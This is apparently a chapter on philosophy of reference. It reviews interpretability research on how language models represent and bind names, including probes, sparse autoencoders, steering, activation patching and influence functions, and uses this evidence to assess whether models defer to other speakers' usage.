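A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. They might collect the states for thousands of occurrences of "Napoleon", some referring to the Emperor and some to aardvarks with the same name, then train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. If the probe sorts the test cases correctly, the states contain information that distinguishes the two uses, though the model may not rely on it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

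Researchers can use a probe only to look for something they already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and interpret each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. Training rewards accurate rewriting with few features, but this doesn't guarantee that each feature stands for only one thing. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) therefore tests autoencoders on words that have several senses.

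To find out whether a state affects the output, researchers can change it while the model runs. In steering, they add a large amount of a feature and see what the model writes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, warn that this can mislead, because steering often pushes a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. The output may then change through parts of the model that the feature doesn't normally affect. Researchers can also copy a feature's ordinary value from one input to another. Copying it into an input that doesn't produce a certain behaviour tests whether the feature is enough to produce that behaviour. Replacing it in an input that does produce the behaviour tests whether the model depends on the feature.

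Training-data attribution estimates which training passages made an output more or less probable, so it concerns the output's origin rather than its mechanism. This bears most directly on the substitution thesis, which holds only if a use of "Cicero" depends on the right texts.

### One name with two bearers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that models lack separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, partly because the token "bat" has the same vector in a zoology book and a cricket report. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a word's representation stays the same after the input stage, using ambiguous names such as "Oxford", which can be a city or a university. Sakata and colleagues ran sentences containing such names through five models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3, and measured whether the internal states for a name formed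 separate groups for its different bearers. These models process text from left to right, so the state for a name can't reflect the words after it. The researchers therefore gave the models each sentence twice and used the state for the name's second occurrence.

On a scale where 1 means complete separation, Llama-2 7B scored 0.38 at layer 0, the model's input, and 0.87 by layer 8. Its internal states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separate at layer 8. At their best layers, the five models scored between about 0.8 and 0.9. So the claim about a single vector holds for a model's input but not for its later layers.

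Sakata and colleagues also looked at different names for the same thing, which should produce similar states. The models did somewhat less well here, scoring 0.66 to 0.8, and did worst when the names looked nothing alike. Llama-2 7B scored only about 0.5 on cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which is also known as "Taugrés".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker like Sita to have, among other things, separate states for separate bearers. But the groups might reflect topics rather than bearers. Sentences about the American state tend to mention Atlanta and sentences about the country tend to mention Tbilisi, so a model that only distinguished American news from news from the Caucasus would produce much the same groups. A harder test would use sentences whose topic suggests the wrong bearer, such as the notice to a cricket club about a trapped animal.

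Che and Li provide evidence that the state at a name also affects what the model writes about the thing named. They asked a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B the same questions under a common name and a rare one. For example, a question might ask for the genre of the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", or call the same game "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Che and Li then copied the whole internal state from the last token of the common name into the same place in the question with the rare name. Accuracy rose by 10.6 points, almost the entire difference, although the question still contained the rare name. The state at that token must therefore carry most of what the model gains from the familiar name when it retrieves facts.

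### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some features track whether a model can recall facts about what a name refers to. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an item known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for autoencoder features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for the invented "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

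When Ferrando and colleagues steered the smaller chat model with the unknown-name feature, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things. Steering with the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. They had found both features in the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline such questions. That training seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned from text.

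Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some features for familiar names were active, though the model evidently didn't have an answer.

These features respond to many names, as a deferential state would, but they represent familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets such signals this way and cites earlier findings that internal representations track how often a term occurred in training. A name can be familiar because many people use it for one man or because they use it for twenty different men, and in either case the model need not represent how any speaker uses it.

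It is also unclear whether models ordinarily rely on these features. Che and Li repeated the steering with the unknown-name feature on 400 questions, and the share that the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature at the name to a high value within its natural range, on 400 new questions, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily have been chance. They also copied values between matched questions about known and unknown things, and the table gives the results as shares of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. The last row shows, for comparison, a set of 147 features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are".

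| What Che and Li copied | Difference produced by adding it | Difference removed by replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| The same average difference, Llama | 89% | 7% |
| Verb agreement features, Pythia | 95% | 95% |

None of the effects in the first two rows was clearly different from zero. The Llama result is harder to interpret. Adding the average difference nearly reproduced the behaviour, but replacing it changed almost nothing, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. The verb agreement features show that a model can depend heavily on states that researchers have identified, and that this method can detect this dependence.

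*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an even wider gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. From layer 5 onward, a simple classifier could separate made-up names from real ones perfectly, but steering the model along the classifier's direction hardly changed its behaviour, and tended to make it fabricate more. So even if a probe could identify which community's usage a model was following, that would not show that the model's use of the name depended on this information.

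### Binding names within a prompt

When a user introduces an aardvark called Napoleon, the model has to connect the name with what the user says about the animal. This connection can't come from the fixed weights, so it must be in the internal states the prompt produces. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this kind of connection in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using prompts such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer Bangkok.

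They proposed that the model marks each name and the country that goes with it with a matching label. In their notation, k is the number of a pair, and the states for a name e and a country a are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms depend on the particular name or country, and the b terms are labels that depend only on the pair it belongs to. Alice and France would both have the labels for pair 0, and Bob and Thailand would have the labels for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country whose label matches his.

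If this is right, researchers should be able to change the model's answer about where Bob lives without changing the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels from 500 examples and used it to exchange the countries' labels in LLaMA-30B. France then had the label that matched Bob's, and the model answered that Bob lived in France. Its accuracy, judged by the original prompt, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' labels instead had the same effect. Exchanging both should match the original pairs again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

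The labels also worked across tasks. In prompts with three names, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from prompts about coloured shapes. The model then answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% by chance and 88% with labels from the original task. Labels from a task about short biographies gave 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) explains how models combine three mechanisms to retrieve such pairs.

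This is the best evidence so far of a mechanism that works for many names and changes the output predictably when researchers alter it. It supports the substitution thesis, because following a user's introduction of a name depends partly on connecting the name with what the user says about its bearer. But the labels represent which things go together in a prompt, not who uses a name for what. The people in these prompts also had different names. To show that binding keeps the user's Napoleon apart from the Emperor, researchers would need to write a prompt about both and swap the labels on the two occurrences of "Napoleon". If the model then said that the aardvark went to Moscow, they would have found part of what separates the two uses.

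### Which source an answer follows

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how a model responds when a user asks whether its answer came from a document in the prompt or from its training. Asked about France's capital, a model may report that it used the document if the document is about Paris, or its own knowledge if the document is irrelevant. When the experimenters changed certain internal states left over from producing the answer, the model's report about its source changed. When they made the same changes while the model was producing an answer, the source it used also changed, even when the instructions favoured the other source.

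A borrower has to do something similar when a name is used one way in the conversation and another way in everything she has read. This state is therefore a promising place to look for whatever selects between the two Napoleons. However, the experiment was about where facts come from, and the state distinguishes a document from memory rather than one speaker from another.

Models also have internal signals about a source's quality, but these can be shallow. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that wording about research methods activates a credibility signal that affects the output. The signal responds to language typical of sound research, but not to inconsistencies among the text's statistics. People can be misled by an impressive style too, but someone who cared about a source's quality would probably think less of it after noticing that its figures didn't add up.

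Citations are also a poor guide to which source a model is following. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document depends on many components spread through the model. These components relied heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same things. A citation may therefore appear because the names match, even if the answer came from somewhere else.

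In the alias experiment, where a model learned more from definitions by a reliable source, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal states recorded which source had defined an alias. They trained probes on those states as the model processed questions about the alias. When the definitions gave the source, then the alias, then the famous name, the probes did no better than chance. They couldn't even distinguish aliases that had a definition from aliases that had none. When the alias came before the source, the probes succeeded. But the model learned more from the reliable source's definitions with both orders.

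The model can therefore favour a good source without keeping a record of it that a simple probe can read. This doesn't undermine the substitution thesis, since Kripke's speaker who misremembers where he heard "Cicero" still refers to the man his actual source was talking about. But it makes it harder to maintain that the model intends to follow reliable sources. If a woman with that intention learns that Smith has been inventing names, she will want to reconsider the names she got from him, and she can do this only if she remembers which they are.

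Models sometimes retain other information about how they learned a name. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six batches of aliases, one after another. Probes could distinguish aliases in the first batch from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to train the probes. Thirty more rounds of training on all the batches mixed together did not reward preserving this difference, but the probes were still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. After some extra training, the model could also correctly state which batch an alias left out of that training came from about 80% of the time.

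This information could be useful when a name passes to a new bearer, as Tarnivek does in 2040, because the later texts have the current usage. But it concerns recency, and a more recent use isn't always a better one. When the experimenters trained the model again on an earlier batch, that batch moved to the most recent position. Training on a reprint of an old atlas could presumably have the same effect.

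### Tracing a name to its training texts

None of these methods identifies the texts from which a model learned a name. Influence functions are meant to do this. They estimate how the model's loss on an answer would change if developers left one passage out of its training. The usual formula is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(passage),

where each g is the gradient of the loss on that text with respect to the weights, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves. Suppose a model has only two weights and H makes no difference. If the gradient for the answer is (2, 1) and the gradient for a passage is (3, 0), the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. A training step on this passage also lowers the loss on the answer, which makes the answer more probable. For a passage with the gradient (0, −2), the influence is −2, and training on it makes the answer less probable. In a large model,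 researchers can only approximate H.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the passages that this method selects are relevant. They trained small GPT-2-type models and tested them on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on the English Wikipedia, then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on what remained. They focused on facts that only the first model had learned, where they knew the removed sentences had made a difference.

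Among the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts, only 19% mentioned both halves. Another 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris but not France. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think their way of scaling the scores favours very short texts. The pattern also appears in larger models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that ordinary keyword search was better than influence methods at finding passages that state a fact, even for a model with 8 billion parameters. But as models improved, the most influential passages overlapped more with those that state the fact.

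These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to know where a model learned a fact, but less so for a theory of reference. A sentence that mentions Warsaw but not Poland can still pass on the name "Warsaw", even though it doesn't pass on the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. About 85% of the influential sentences mentioned at least one of the two things the fact connects, which is roughly what one would expect if a model learned to use a name from many scattered uses.

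Sindlinger and colleagues identified mentions by matching text, so their counts don't distinguish between people or places that share a name. A sentence about Warsaw, Indiana, could count as a mention of the Polish capital. To find out whether a use of a name depends on passages about its bearer, researchers would need a case like that of the two musicians called John Williams. They could compute how much every passage containing the name influences a sentence about the composer, and check whether passages about him have more influence than passages about the guitarist. To confirm the result, they would also have to retrain the model with a different name in the passages about the composer and check whether only sentences about him changed.

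### The missing parts of the role

The experiments cover some of what a deferential state would have to do, but not the parts that are specific to deference.

| Part of the role | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Separate states for a name's different bearers | Found, though topic may explain some of the separation |
| One mechanism for many names | Found for familiarity and for binding within a prompt |
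| Effect on the output when researchers alter it | Strong for binding labels, weak for single familiarity features at ordinary values |
| Record of which source defined a name | Sought with probes, which failed for one word order and succeeded for another |
| Sensitivity to how good a source is | Found for the style of a text, but not for the consistency of its figures |
| Representation of how other speakers use a name | Not tested in any of these studies |
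| Correction of usage through that representation | Not tested in any of these studies |

Researchers could look for the last two parts in a model that had learned the island names from the Bureau and the Newsletter. They would measure how the model's internal states differed between following the Bureau's use of a name and following the Newsletter's, and average the difference over many names. They would then add the average difference, at ordinary strength, to the model's states while it answered a question about a name left out of the average. If the difference represented whose usage it was following, the model's answer should switch from one island to the other. Its answers about the numbered islands should stay the same, since island 14 has a red lighthouse whatever anyone calls it.

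To test correction, the researchers would show the model two notices from the Bureau. One would move the name Tarnivek to island 16, and the other would say that the lighthouse on island 14 had been painted blue. They would then hold the state they had found at its earlier value while the model answered questions. If the state drives the correction of usage, the model should go on using Tarnivek for island 14 but still answer that the lighthouse there is blue. If the model accepted both notices as usual, either it corrects usage through another mechanism or several parts of it carry the same information, as may have happened with Llama. The researchers would have to alter those parts together before concluding that the model had only a collection of separate habits.
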